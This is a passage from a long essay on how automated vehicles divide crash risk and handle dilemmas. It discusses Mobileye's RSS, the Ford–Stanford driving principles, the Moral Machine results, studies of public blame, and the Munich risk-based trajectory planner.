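Treating every car in front as if it could stop instantly would be safest, but traffic would hardly flow. Mobileye therefore wanted regulators to choose the values. This is sensible, because the choice trades one person's journey time against another's safety. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, by then Mobileye's chief technology officer, said in *How Will Self-Driving Cars Learn to Make Life-and-Death Choices?* (Berk, 2024) that the trade-off between safety and speed affects "99% of the moral questions" about automated vehicles. Von Hugo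 had used the same figure in 2016 for the share of engineering work that goes into prevention.

Shalev-Shwartz also told Berk that a carmaker could tune the software to its brand, so that an automated sports car drove more aggressively than a minivan. He argued that it should make no difference who owns a car. The two claims are compatible if the tuning affects only comfort. If it also changed the values in the formula, the buyer of the sports car would be paying for smaller gaps, and the people around it would share the extra risk.

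### When the formula runs out

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that no car can be guaranteed to avoid crashes. Their example, similar to Goodall's boxed-in car, is a car surrounded by traffic on a busy motorway. Their goal is a car that never causes a crash and makes up for other people's reasonable mistakes.

If the car in front hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, it stops more abruptly than the formula allows for. A car following at 40.4 metres would hit it at about 51 km/h if it braked only at the required 4 m/s². At 8 m/s² it would stop with about 2.5 metres to spare. The fifth rule requires it to brake that hard if it can, so RSS requires a car to do more than avoid being at fault.

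But suppose the car in front had cut in a moment earlier, so that braking could not prevent a crash, and there is a motorcyclist in the next lane. The fifth rule doesn't let the automated car swerve into the motorcyclist. If the car could scrape along a barrier instead of hitting the car in front squarely, the rule would give no reason to prefer the milder crash, because it is about avoiding crashes and both paths end in one. Under RSS, blame still falls on whoever failed to respond properly when the gap became unsafe. That may be the driver who cut in, but the crash also involves the child in his back seat, who did nothing wrong.

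Other companies have similar systems. Nvidia's Safety Force Field has each vehicle claim a space on the road and avoid conflicts over it, and Motional's Rule Books rank the rules of driving by priority. A car that follows any of these systems will cause fewer crashes, which probably matters more to pedestrians than any rule for dilemmas. But the systems don't answer the question put to von Hugo. Engineers at Ford thought that traffic law might answer it.

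### Ford and Stanford look to the law

Ford has a corporate policy of always following the law, and its engineers wondered whether that applied to an automated car that could avoid a crash only by breaking a traffic rule. They worked on the problem with Chris Gerdes, the Stanford engineer whose 2015-era workshop had drawn people from Tesla and Google. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, published the result, a short set of principles in order of priority:

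- The car keeps its duty of care to every road user, and never breaches its duty to one in order to resolve a conflict with another.
- The car may break a traffic rule if that is necessary to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if obeying would do greater harm, and if nobody else's safety suffers for it.
- Otherwise the car obeys every explicit traffic rule. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may interpret it in favour of keeping traffic moving, as long as the risk is reasonable.

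American courts already excuse some traffic offences in this way. Under the defence of necessity, a driver admits breaking the rule but argues that there was no reasonable alternative and that breaking it prevented more harm than it caused. In a Californian case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". A Texas court held in 2016 that a driver may leave the lane, if it is prudent, to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane or a fallen branch like the one in Patrick Lin's example.

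To turn the principles into software, D'Amato and colleagues draw boundaries around the car. The outermost boundary concerns comfort. The next is the smallest distance from other people and objects that satisfies the duty of care. This distance varies with speed, weather and whether the other party is a pedestrian or a vehicle. The innermost boundary is contact, plus a margin for sensor error. A person or object about to cross the inner boundaries is the "imminent hazard", and the car may do a lot to avoid it, as long as it does not come too close to anyone else.

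### The cyclist who swerves

Imagine a cyclist who swerves in front of an automated car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. The car's planning software looks for a path in this order:

1. It tries to miss the cyclist while obeying traffic law and keeping a proper distance from everyone.
2. If that fails, it accepts passing too close to the cyclist, but still keeps its distance from everyone else and obeys traffic law.
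3. If that fails, it may cross the double yellow line, provided that it endangers nobody else and can return to lawful driving or reach a safe stop.
4. If nothing avoids the collision, it brakes and steers as hard as it physically can to soften the blow, while keeping its distance from everyone but the cyclist.

If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and the cyclist is unharmed. If another car is coming, the automated car stays in its lane, brakes and hits the cyclist as gently as it can. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes explained that the car resolves the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else. People who follow the rules of the road would have "nothing to fear from automated vehicles".

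The Ford and Stanford approach sometimes leads to more deaths on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cyclist has a 0.30 risk of death if the car stays in its lane. Swerving would remove that risk but expose the oncoming driver and the car's own occupant to a 0.05 risk each. A car that minimised expected deaths would swerve, but the Ford and Stanford car would not. Gerdes replies that no software could know these figures. He also thinks that a company whose car took one life to save five would face serious liability. D'Amato and colleagues add a moral argument that people have rights that the prospect of fewer deaths overall does not override.

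The moral reason is better than Gerdes's point about uncertainty, which repeats von Hugo's and has the same weakness. Someone driving lawfully in the opposite lane has a real complaint if a machine steers into her to save a stranger. Most participants in the German debate about "uninvolved" people reach the same conclusion.

The principles go further than that complaint requires, because D'Amato and colleagues count any collision as harm "independent of severity". The car may not clip the oncoming vehicle's mirror even to save the cyclist's life. How often this matters depends on the size of the duty-of-care boundary. A swerve that leaves half a metre between the car and the oncoming vehicle is lawful under a boundary of 0.4 metres but forbidden under one of 0.6. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too wide a boundary could rule out a workable escape, but they leave its size to the developer.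 The engineer who sets it will therefore decide some of these cases without comparing two lives.

Gerdes's explanation also doesn't fully match the engineering. He talks about a person who broke a duty to the car, but the imminent hazard can also be a falling object, an animal, or a person whom the automated car itself endangered by failing to keep its distance. If the car passed too close and the cyclist wobbled, the cyclist is still the hazard, and the car is still not allowed to involve anyone else. That may be the right result for the oncoming driver, but the cyclist is not bearing the consequences of his own mistake.

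### The wall

If a pedestrian steps out and the car can miss her only by steering into a wall with nobody nearby, the swerve endangers only the people in the car. D'Amato and colleagues do not discuss this case or say what the occupants are owed.

Their wording suggests that the car should hit the pedestrian. The core requirement forbids the car to bring other "actors and/or objects" inside its duty-of-care boundary, and a wall is an object. They also conclude that a car facing one collision will not deliberately cause another to avoid the first. Since every collision counts as the same harm, hitting the wall is no better than hitting the pedestrian, and the car has no permission to leave its lane. A few narrower passages protect only other "actors" and might allow the car to hit the wall. But an engineer who followed the document as a whole would probably build a car that brakes in its lane.

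The reasons behind the principles don't support that answer nearly as well. Steering into the wall doesn't use anyone on the road as a means to save somebody else, and it doesn't draw an outsider into the crash. Whether it wrongs anybody depends on how one sees the occupants. If they are innocent third parties, owed the same care as the driver in the opposite lane, the car must not hurt them to save the pedestrian. If they and their car are one side of the conflict, the car may steer into the wall, because the harm stays with people already involved. Gerdes gives some support to the first view when he describes dilemmas as cases where a car can't meet its obligations to "all road users and its passengers" at once, but he doesn't say how strong the obligation to passengers is.

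Speed ought to matter too. At 25 km/h, belted passengers with airbags would very likely survive hitting the wall without serious injury, while the pedestrian could be badly hurt. At 90 km/h, the wall might kill all the passengers. The principles treat both cases alike, as a choice between one collision and another. The law they rest on is more flexible, since the necessity defence depends on whether the harm avoided outweighs the harm done, and a jury could easily decide that a life outweighs minor injuries and damage to a car. Read strictly, the principles would even forbid an empty delivery vehicle from hitting the wall, which is the sacrifice that Nuro offered.

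So the principles mostly determine what the car does, but they give no reason why the pedestrian should be the one to suffer. In this one case the result is the same as von Hugo's, but it follows from traffic law, with no mention of saving the occupant first.

The principles don't always put the car's occupants first, though. If a lorry drifts into the car's lane and the only escape is a pavement with a pedestrian on it, the Ford and Stanford car stays on the road and its occupants take the impact, whereas a car that gave them priority would mount the pavement. Ford deserves credit for helping to publish a rule that buyers might not like. According to Gerdes, the company was using the work in early 2023 to develop requirements for automated vehicles.

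### "Will never choose who dies"

Few company statements since then have been as specific. *Preventing Fatal Collisions*, by the automated-lorry developer Aurora, describes how the company's software predicted that another vehicle would run a red light, waited, and drove on once the vehicle had passed. Volvo's Martin Kristensson told Berk that its automated cars would drive calmly and within speed limits. These are good reasons to want such vehicles on the road, but they concern preventing emergencies.

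Waymo has answered in much the same way. David Margines, a product director at the company, told Berk that automated driving removes causes of crashes such as speeding, tiredness and alcohol. In August 2026 Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, told an audience at Stanford that the company wanted to be "the world's most trusted driver" (McDowell, 2026). She contrasted this goal with the current human toll on the roads, which she put at 1.2 million people.

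Margines was much more forthcoming about animals. With a moose or a deer, Waymo's priority is to reduce the chance of injury to people by manoeuvring around the animal. With a chipmunk or a bird, the software takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous. This is a reasonable ranking, and Waymo can evidently explain whose safety its software puts first, at least when the choice is between people and animals.

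Statements about overall safety have also drawn criticism. Wilson (2025), in *The False ‘Trolley Problem’ At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate*, objected to Waymo's having a "plan" for when one of its cars kills someone. An interviewer had asked Mawakana whether society would accept such a death, and the version of the essay on the transport site Streetsblog compared her to a bystander ready to pull the lever. Wilson wanted streets on which nobody dies. That is an admirable goal for governments, but a company that puts cars on today's streets would be reckless not to have a plan. The comparison also mixes the question of how many deaths a transport system should tolerate with the question of whom a car protects in one emergency.

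David Twohig, a former Waymo engineer, went furthest, calling the trolley problem a myth. He argued that an automated car could not, in theory, get into a situation where it was unable to prevent the crash. The French motoring site Caradisiac reported his view in August 2026 under the headline *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* ("Autonomous cars will never choose who must live and die"). The site itself added, "Vraiment ?" ("Really?").

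Taken literally, Twohig's claim is wrong. Mobileye's car with traffic on every side is a counterexample from inside the industry, and Gerdes lists others, including a mechanical failure, a falling tree and a sinkhole. Toyota had conceded the point years earlier. A weaker claim, that a well-driven car will seldom have to choose between victims, is quite plausible. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car going too fast to stop has usually also lost the control it would need to choose whom to hit.

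### What the thought experiment is for

In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2019) accepts for the sake of argument Himmelreich's point that trolley cases won't happen, but denies that this makes them irrelevant. That conclusion assumes that only cases that do happen can teach us anything, and Keeling uses a comparison with ideal gases to try to refute that assumption.

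Keeling's example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill people, or it can accelerate into him, which kills him but deflects the skid. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram him, but most people would say that it may brake. So minimising harm can't be all that matters, and an engineer who makes it the car's whole purpose has made a moral mistake, even if no motorcyclist ever skids that way.

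A second objection is that real crashes involve risk, while the outcomes in trolley cases are certain. Keeling answers that trolley cases bear only on how bad each outcome is (the s in Goodall's cost function), not on how likely it is. Whether killing someone is worse than failing to save him is the same question at a probability of 1 or 0.1. Keeling's main claim survives, but he should concede more, because some moral questions, such as how much risk a person may impose on a stranger for convenience, arise only when outcomes are uncertain.

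He also concedes, as engineers had been asking, that nobody should program trolley cases into a car as rules for crashes. The car would lack information on how many people were involved and how likely each was to survive, and a trained neural network doesn't follow such rules anyway. Designers can use the cases to learn what matters, and they then have to find a way to build it.

On this view, companies that dismissed the trolley problem had been answering it. Mobileye's fifth rule, which has a car avoid a crash only if doing so causes no other crash, leads to the same conclusion about the motorcyclist as Keeling's. So does the duty of care in the Ford and Stanford principles, and D'Amato and colleagues support that duty by citing Judith Jarvis Thomson's paper on the trolley problem. The dispute is mainly about whether a company has to show its reasoning for the cases it hopes to avoid, and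 less about whether moral reasoning belongs in the design.

Gerdes, who has more sympathy for the engineers than most of their critics do, thinks a company should at least be able to say what its car would do. He told Stanford HAI that manufacturers can fairly insist that they are not programming trolley problems. But even a car with no rule for an unavoidable collision "would nevertheless behave in some way", whether someone designed the behaviour or it emerged from other rules. It is also fair to ask what a car following Gerdes's own principles would do in the case of the wall. General Motors and Nvidia already describe testing rare and dangerous situations in simulation, so a company could run that case at several speeds, with and without passengers, and publish which way the car goes.

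## 2018 to 2026: How the public reacts and whom it blames

The outcry of October 2016 suggests that the public would react badly if a carmaker tested its car in the case of the wall and published the result. But that was one episode, and jokes about millionaires and a story about a group of children contributed to it. Psychologists have since studied separately whom people want a car to spare, when a machine's behaviour makes them angry, and whom they blame after a crash.

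### Forty million choices

The largest set of answers comes from the Moral Machine, a game-like website. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories. Each scenario showed a car with failed brakes that would kill one group if it stayed on course and another if it swerved. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred, usually for 13 scenarios in a row. The site varied nine factors, including the number of people in each group, their ages, and whether they were in the car or on the crossing ahead.

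The researchers then calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the elderly. The difference for age was 0.49, which means visitors spared the young over the elderly about 75% of the time. Visitors also preferred to spare pedestrians over passengers, but Awad and colleagues call this preference weak, and it ranks eighth of the nine. The weakest preference was for letting the car stay on course, with a difference of 0.06, or a split of about 53 to 47.

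If people lean only slightly towards pedestrians, disagreement with von Hugo's ranking explains little of the anger at Mercedes-Benz. But a weak average can also come from two camps with strong opposing views. If 55% of visitors always saved the pedestrians and 45% always saved the passengers, the difference would be only 0.10, yet any company that announced a rule would contradict close to half of them. The camps would not divide by sex, age, income, education, politics or religion, because every group the researchers compared leaned the same way on average.

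The result for passengers and pedestrians is also one of the less reliable ones. About 70% of the participants were men. When Awad and colleagues re-weighted the American answers to match the US population, this preference changed, while the others hardly did.

Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara raised a more basic objection in 2021, which is that visitors had to choose. Someone who thinks age should make no difference still had to kill either the child or the old man, and might have picked the old man just to break the tie. That choice counted as much as one made by someone who wants cars to target the elderly. The 0.49 therefore measures how often people prefer the young when forced to choose, and may greatly exaggerate how many want a car to take age into account. People tend to favour equal treatment when they are free to choose it.

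Toby Walsh, an Australian professor of artificial intelligence, said in *Moral decisions for driverless cars*, Scimex's collection of experts' reactions, that he had deliberately chosen answers that killed as many people as possible and that, as far as he knew, the site kept them. He also warned that people may not behave as they say they will. That matters less here, since the site asked what a car should do, not what the visitor would do at the wheel. His stronger objection was that a survey of attitudes can't settle how cars ought to drive.

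Awad and colleagues did not ask governments to follow the majority. They warned that a government which gave children no special status should expect a "strong backlash" when a car sacrificed children. This forecast is plausible, but their website recorded preferences and did not measure how angry anyone would be.

### The view from the pavement

People's answers to moral dilemmas change with the position they imagine themselves in. In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (2021), participants who took the pedestrian's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the passenger than those who took the passenger's. Still, most participants who took the passenger's perspective would have sacrificed the passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

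*Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019) found the same effect, with uninvolved observers falling between the two sides. It also found that people intuitively preferred to sacrifice the car and its passengers, whatever their perspective. People who read in 2016 that a Mercedes would run over pedestrians were probably reacting quickly, and probably not imagining themselves as passengers. Both tendencies would have turned them against occupant priority, which fits Nyholm's suggestion that the critics were judging other people's cars.

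Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tried to close the gap that Bonnefon and colleagues had found between the car people call moral and the car they would buy. In their first experiment, 300 people read about a car with one passenger heading for ten pedestrians. Some read only about the passenger's position. Others read that they, or in some versions a stranger, could be either the passenger or one of the ten. Everyone rated how moral it was to swerve and to stay on course, then divided an imaginary £50,000 between a car that swerves and one that doesn't. The gap disappeared among people who had considered both positions, and they preferred to buy the car that swerves to save the ten.

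Participants spent no real money, and the scenario gave them even odds of being inside or outside the car, which an owner who drives everywhere doesn't face. But the experiment suggests that part of the original gap came from the wording. Von Hugo's "Save the one in the car" presented the choice only from the occupant's position, while most readers saw it from outside the car.

An earlier experiment complicates this. In a 2020 study, described in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* (2021), Gill weighed one occupant's safety against one pedestrian's. When participants imagined driving an ordinary car, they tended to put the pedestrian first, but they expected an automated car to be more protective of its occupant. On this evidence, Mercedes-Benz announced roughly what people already expected of such cars. However, people may not approve of what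 they expect, and they may tolerate a preference they only suspect more easily than one a manager confirms.

### Is the question a distraction?

Carmakers and several academics have called these dilemmas a distraction from more urgent problems. Gill thought someone should ask potential buyers. In the 2021 paper's main study, 1,006 Americans divided 100 points among ten challenges by how important it was to overcome each one before they would consider an automated vehicle.

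| Challenge | Average points |
|---|---|
| Whether to harm the passenger or the pedestrian | 13.8 |
| Bad weather | 12.1 |
| Recognising all objects | 11.4 |
| Coping with inner cities | 10.0 |
| Whether to protect the young or the old | 9.8 |
| Who is liable for harm | 9.6 |
| Recognising gestures | 9.6 |
| Who pays traffic fines | 8.5 |
| Data privacy | 8.2 |
| When to drive through a yellow light | 7.0 |

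Gill repeated the exercise with 672 Canadian business students, who divided the points by risk instead of importance. The passenger-or-pedestrian question again received the most points. In the American sample, it was also the only one of the ten questions whose score helped to predict whether people would buy an automated car, and those who gave it more points were less willing to do so.

Gill concludes that the dilemma is the most critical issue for buyers. It clearly ranks first, but its lead is small, since an even split would have given every item 10 points. The ranking also depends on how Gill divided up the list. The four technical challenges together received 43 points, more than the 39 for the four ethical ones. If Gill had combined "bad weather" and "recognising all objects" into one item about whether the car can detect what is around it, that item might well have come first. The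 wording matters too, because the dilemma mentions unavoidable harm to a person, while readers of the weather item have to imagine the crash.

Participants had also just read an explanation of every challenge and passed a test on it. More than 85% had never taken part in research on such dilemmas, so many may have been ranking a worry they had just acquired. People who already disliked automated cars might also have given the most points to the most frightening item, which would produce the link with buying.

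Gill's explanation is that people judge a risk by the dread it inspires and largely ignore its probability, as they do with plane crashes. Gill thus concedes much of what engineers say about how rare the dilemma is, and the two sides are mostly answering different questions. Engineers who call the dilemma a distraction mean that an hour spent on it saves fewer lives than an hour spent on detecting pedestrians in the rain, and they are probably right. Gill argues that buyers want an answer anyway. A company can't refute that by citing the odds, but it also can't learn from the survey which answer would reassure buyers.

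### Discrimination without a motive

Unlike the studies above, *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, measured anger at a company whose software treats some people worse than others, though in hiring rather than driving. In most of its eight studies, participants read about a technology company that employed almost no women because the first stage of screening gave women lower ratings. Some read that an algorithm did the screening, and others that a human personnel specialist did. Scores in the table run from 0 to 100 unless otherwise noted.

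| Study | Participants | What they rated | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | Prejudiced motive of the screener | 54.0 | 72.4 |
| 2 | 770 | Outrage at the discrimination | 61.1 | 73.4 |
| 3 | 458 | Outrage at the company | 64.5 | 60.2 (no significant difference) |
| 4 | 211 | Blame, punishment and anger directed at the company | 54.4 | 59.7 |
| 5 | 155 Norwegian technology workers | Outrage, from 1 to 7 | 6.16 | 6.60 |
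| 6 | 783 | Outrage, from 1 to 7 | 5.52 | 5.85 |
| 8 | 225 men | Company's liability for intentional discrimination | 49.1 | 66.6 |

The seventh study compared an algorithm described as thinking like a person with one described as a tool, and included no human screener. It found no difference in outrage, although people saw more prejudice in the humanlike algorithm.

Bigman and colleagues argue that people are less angry when an algorithm rates women lower because they are less inclined to think that it dislikes women. In the second study, the difference in outrage was no longer significant once the researchers had accounted for perceived motive. Ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to be the cause, because the Norwegian workers who said they knew most about artificial intelligence showed the largest difference.

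The benefit to the company is less certain than the paper's title might suggest. In the third study, participants were angrier at the company with the algorithm before they heard about any discrimination, because it let a machine screen people (23.6 against 11.4). Hearing about the discrimination then raised their anger by 41 points, compared with 49 for the company with the human screener, so they ended up roughly as angry at one company as at the other. Carmakers may start with a similar disadvantage, since Gill's American participants were about as afraid of automated vehicles as they were excited by them.

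When the screening favoured women, participants in the fourth study also praised the company less if an algorithm was responsible (41.9 against 50.8). A carmaker whose software gave cyclists unusual protection might likewise get less praise than a careful driver would.

### From hiring to driving

Some of this probably carries over to cars. A fleet that exposes pedestrians to unnecessary danger is a lot like a biased screening program, because the harm is a pattern over many cases that no single case proves. If people react to motive, they may stay fairly calm about a pattern that looks like a side effect. Uber's braking threshold would be an example, since the company introduced it to deal with false alarms, not to favour anyone.

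But the motive can't be the same, since nobody supposes that a carmaker hates pedestrians in the way that a personnel specialist might be hostile to women. A carmaker's plausible bad motive is commercial, to sell its customers safety by putting other people at risk. Motive also matters less to the harm itself. A woman who loses a job to prejudice suffers an insult as well as the loss, whereas the programmers' motives don't change the harm to a pedestrian who is killed.

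The finding on liability applies least to automated driving. Participants in the eighth study learned that the lawsuit required proof of intentional prejudice, so those who found the company less liable when an algorithm had done the rating were partly just applying that requirement. An injured pedestrian would more often sue over carelessness or a defective product, and neither claim requires proof that anyone meant to hurt her.

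### What an announcement adds

An algorithm seems to lack intention, but an announced policy might supply it. In comments to Scimex, Jay Katupitiya, an engineer at the University of New South Wales, imagined a driver telling a court that he had steered left to save a young person, knowing that it would kill a frail old one. Katupitiya thought that "programming these intentions is more immoral than not". A driver who swerved the same way in panic would have caused the same death, but without that intention.

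The closest experimental evidence is Bigman and colleagues' sixth study. Besides the groups who read about a human screener or an algorithm alone, two groups also learned about the algorithm's programmers. One read that the software came from a company known for its hostility to women, where men earned more, and the other that it came from a company run by women, with equal pay. The discrimination was identical, but outrage averaged 5.83 in the first group, almost the same as for the human screener (5.85), and 4.96 in the second. The difference between these two groups was over twice the difference between the human screener and the algorithm alone.

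So people do read the makers' motives into software, at least in hiring. A stated rule is more direct evidence of a company's intentions than its reputation as an employer, so it would probably have at least as strong an effect. There are two reasons for caution. As Bigman and colleagues acknowledge, participants may have disliked the sexist company and let that affect their other judgments. A company that announces a rule can also give its reasons, which the fictional programmers did not. Von Hugo gave his, but most headlines left them out, and readers then supplied a motive of their own.

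De Freitas and Cikara found more outrage at automated vehicles that kill selectively than at ones that kill without distinguishing between people. The selection offended people more than who died. Most would rather save a child than an old person, yet they were angrier at a car that deliberately killed the old person instead of the child than at one that killed the child without selecting.

This could explain why Mercedes-Benz provoked such fury even though the public's preference for pedestrians is weak. Perhaps people objected more to a company ranking anybody than to pedestrians coming second. If so, a carmaker that announced "pedestrians first" might also provoke anger, though from different people. But many people regard ranking by age as discrimination, whereas they might see putting a car's occupants first as a duty, like a captain's to his passengers. The experiment makes this explanation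 more likely but does not establish it.

### Blame after a crash

People don't need a motive to blame someone for a crash. Automation seems to protect a company from blame only when a human in the car can share it. Several of the Moral Machine's researchers tested this in five experiments published in 2020. Participants read about a car with two drivers, one driving and the other supposed to step in. Either could be a human or software. When only one driver made a mistake and a pedestrian died, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or software. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

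In the first experiment, with 786 participants, the human received about 17 more points of blame than the machine on a 100-point scale. In the last, a representative sample of 2,000 Americans read a realistic news report, and the difference shrank to 2.6 points. The human received more blame in all five experiments, but a carmaker would be unwise to count on much protection from this. The protection also depends on having a human there. In the second experiment, the software and its maker received 59.5 points of blame when a human was supposed to supervise and 75.6 when the car drove alone.

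The researchers worried that juries would therefore be too lenient towards companies that sell driver assistance. With fully automated vehicles, juries may instead be too harsh. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) review studies in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* in which members of the public blamed such a vehicle more than a human driver for the same crash. They then tested 967 judges, mostly from American state courts, at training conferences.

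In their first study, 531 judges read about a taxi that hit a jaywalking pedestrian as she glanced at her phone. Glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the human driver or the car's sensors. The judges also read that automated and human-driven cars had similar accident rates. On average, they assigned 52% of the fault to the automated taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. This difference would often decide whether the pedestrian received compensation, because she would get nothing if she was more than half to blame. She would have received some compensation from 67% of the judges' rulings if software was driving, and from 51% if a human was.

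A different set of 436 judges decided how much to award a blameless pedestrian for pain and suffering. The average was $330,000 when the taxi was automated and $256,000 when it had a driver. The median was $100,000 in both cases, and the difference in averages came largely from extreme awards. Twenty-one judges awarded nothing when the taxi had a driver, compared with nine when it was automated. Nearly a quarter of the judges declined to name a figure, and many of those said they had too little information.

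Rachlinski and Wistrich call this bias. They have a strong case on the damages, since the injury was the same. The verdict on fault is easier to defend, as they partly concede. A driver who is dazzled for a second is unlucky, but engineers could have tested their sensors against mirrored buildings beforehand. A judge who expects more of the engineers is applying the same standard that Goodall and Gerdes apply to decisions made in advance.

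These results seem to contradict the hiring studies, where people judged the machine less harshly. The most likely reason is that people condemn discrimination partly for the ill will behind it, which they doubt a machine can have, whereas they condemn a crash for the failure to prevent it, and they expect machines to be good at preventing crashes. If a carmaker has said that its cars put occupants first, people could blame it both for failing to prevent a crash and for meaning the pedestrian to come second.

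### The missing experiment

That last step is a guess, because nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing how people react to a crash when the carmaker had told them its rule and when it had said nothing. In the judges' study, the taxi hit the pedestrian because of glare, not because of a rule. Bonnefon warned in 2016 that the backlash would be huge if someone died because of the Mercedes rule, but this is still untested.

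The experiment would be fairly easy to run. Five groups would read about the same crash, in which an automated car brakes in its lane, a pedestrian dies and the occupant is unhurt. Each group would read a different account of the company's earlier conduct. In the first four, the company had said nothing, announced that occupants come first, announced that everyone counts equally, or explained that its cars always brake in their lane and why. In the fifth, it had said nothing publicly, but a journalist had found a preference for occupants in its internal documents. Further groups would read the statements without any crash, since that was the situation in 2016. Participants would then rate their outrage, the company's motive and its share of the blame, and say what damages it should pay. Because the car does the same thing in every crash account, any difference between the five groups would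 come from what the company had said or hidden.

The comparison between the announced rule and the hidden one would matter most to a carmaker. If people are angrier about the hidden rule, a company that has one is better off publishing it before a crash reveals it. If they are angrier about the announced one, publishing does a company more harm than keeping the rule secret, and no carmaker is likely to publish unless a regulator makes all of them do so at once.

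## 2019 to 2026: How ordinary driving divides risk between occupants and pedestrians

Most of the risk a car creates is divided between its occupants and other road users before any emergency begins, for example by how fast it passes a parked van or how much room it leaves a cyclist. The effect of any one trip is tiny, but it adds up across a fleet.

In March 2019, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, pointed out that a car built only to avoid crashes has no way to choose between harms once a crash is unavoidable. They and two colleagues also described a version of the trolley problem in which nobody picks a victim. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, call it the statistical trolley problem. Their example is a car in the middle lane between a truck and a cyclist. The closer it keeps to the cyclist,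 the more risk it moves from its own occupants to the cyclist. They then compare two invented programs over a whole fleet:

| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Awad and colleagues leave the choice between the programs open. Program A cuts deaths by 81% among passengers and 75% among cyclists, whereas Program B cuts them by 99% and 5%. The two would score equally on any test based on total deaths. Bonnefon's European expert group recommended in 2020 that automated vehicles should at least not increase the harm to their users or to other road users (quoted in Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics of automated vehicles*). Even Program B would meet that minimum, because cyclist deaths would still fall from 20 to 19.

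Program A still seems clearly better, because cyclists create little of the danger on the road and get almost none of the benefit from Program B. The choice would be harder if Program A killed 25 people in total.

The bull bar in the 2019 title is a metal frame bolted to the front of a vehicle, originally to protect it from animals. A rigid bar protects the bodywork but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian. Drivers who fit one aren't choosing a victim, and after a single crash it is hard to prove that the pedestrian would have lived without the bar. The harm shows up only across many crashes, but in 2005 the European Union still adopted rules that require new bull bars to pass pedestrian-impact tests.

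Software that keeps a car slightly nearer the cyclist than the truck could have a similar effect, but an inspector can't see it by looking at the car. A regulator can't simply ban it like a rigid bar, because every car has to drive somewhere in its lane. Staying midway between two vehicles may make a collision least likely, while moving towards a lone cyclist lowers the chance of hitting a car with four people inside. According to Horasis' *The ethics of autonomous driving*, researchers in Ingolstadt asked people in Germany where they would position the car, and respondents took account of both the probability and severity of a crash.

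### A child behind a van

Speed divides risk in the same way. Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van, 12 metres ahead of an automated car. The car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 m/s². At a speed of v m/s, it travels 0.5v metres before braking and v²/12 metres while braking. The total is 12 metres when v is about 9.4 m/s (34 km/h), so at any higher speed the car hits the child.

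| Speed | Stopping distance | Speed on hitting the child | Time to drive 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10.0 m | no collision | 24.0 s |
| 40 km/h | 15.8 m | 24 km/h | 18.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 23.0 m | 41 km/h | 14.4 s |

Driving past 200 metres of parked vehicles at 50 km/h instead of 30 saves the occupants 9.6 seconds. If a fleet did this 50 million times a year, and a child stepped out 12 metres ahead once in every 5 million passes, ten children would step out each year. The cars would stop in time for all ten at 30 km/h but hit all ten at 50 km/h. The higher speed would save the occupants about 133,000 hours in total, or roughly 13,000 hours for each child struck.

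The law may not settle the matter. If the limit is 50 km/h, the faster car obeys it, although, as Reed and colleagues note, Britain's Highway Code warns that driving at the limit isn't safe in all conditions. Mobileye's rule about taking care where the view is limited applies here, but someone still has to decide what the car should expect. If engineers plan for a child who steps out 3 metres ahead, the car has to slow to 13 km/h, and if they accept no risk at all, it can't drive past the van.

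### The Munich planner

Maximilian Geisslinger and two colleagues at the Technical University of Munich built planning software that makes such trade-offs explicit. The planner in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each one creates for every road user it can detect. The car starts along the best path, and the planner runs again a tenth of a second later.

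As in Goodall's cost function, the planner multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm it would do:

R = p × H

The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other people will go. H runs from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm) and depends partly on how abruptly the collision would change a person's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is:

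Δv = (mass of B ÷ combined mass) × speed at which they meet

Suppose a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist from behind while travelling 5 m/s faster, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. The planner converts these speed changes into probabilities of serious injury, using curves fitted to American crash records, with separate curves for vulnerable road users and people in vehicles. The model does not account for property damage or personal characteristics such as age and gender.

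Five principles then guide the choice of path:

- Maximum acceptable risk: the planner rejects any path above a set limit, unless it has no other.
- Overall risk: it prefers the lowest average risk across all road users.
- Equality: it prefers small differences between one person's risk and another's.
- Maximin: it tries to reduce the worst harm that could happen to anyone, however unlikely.
- Responsibility: it gives somewhat less weight to the risk of people who helped to create the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule. Motorists carry a little responsibility in every case, because of the mass they bring to the road.

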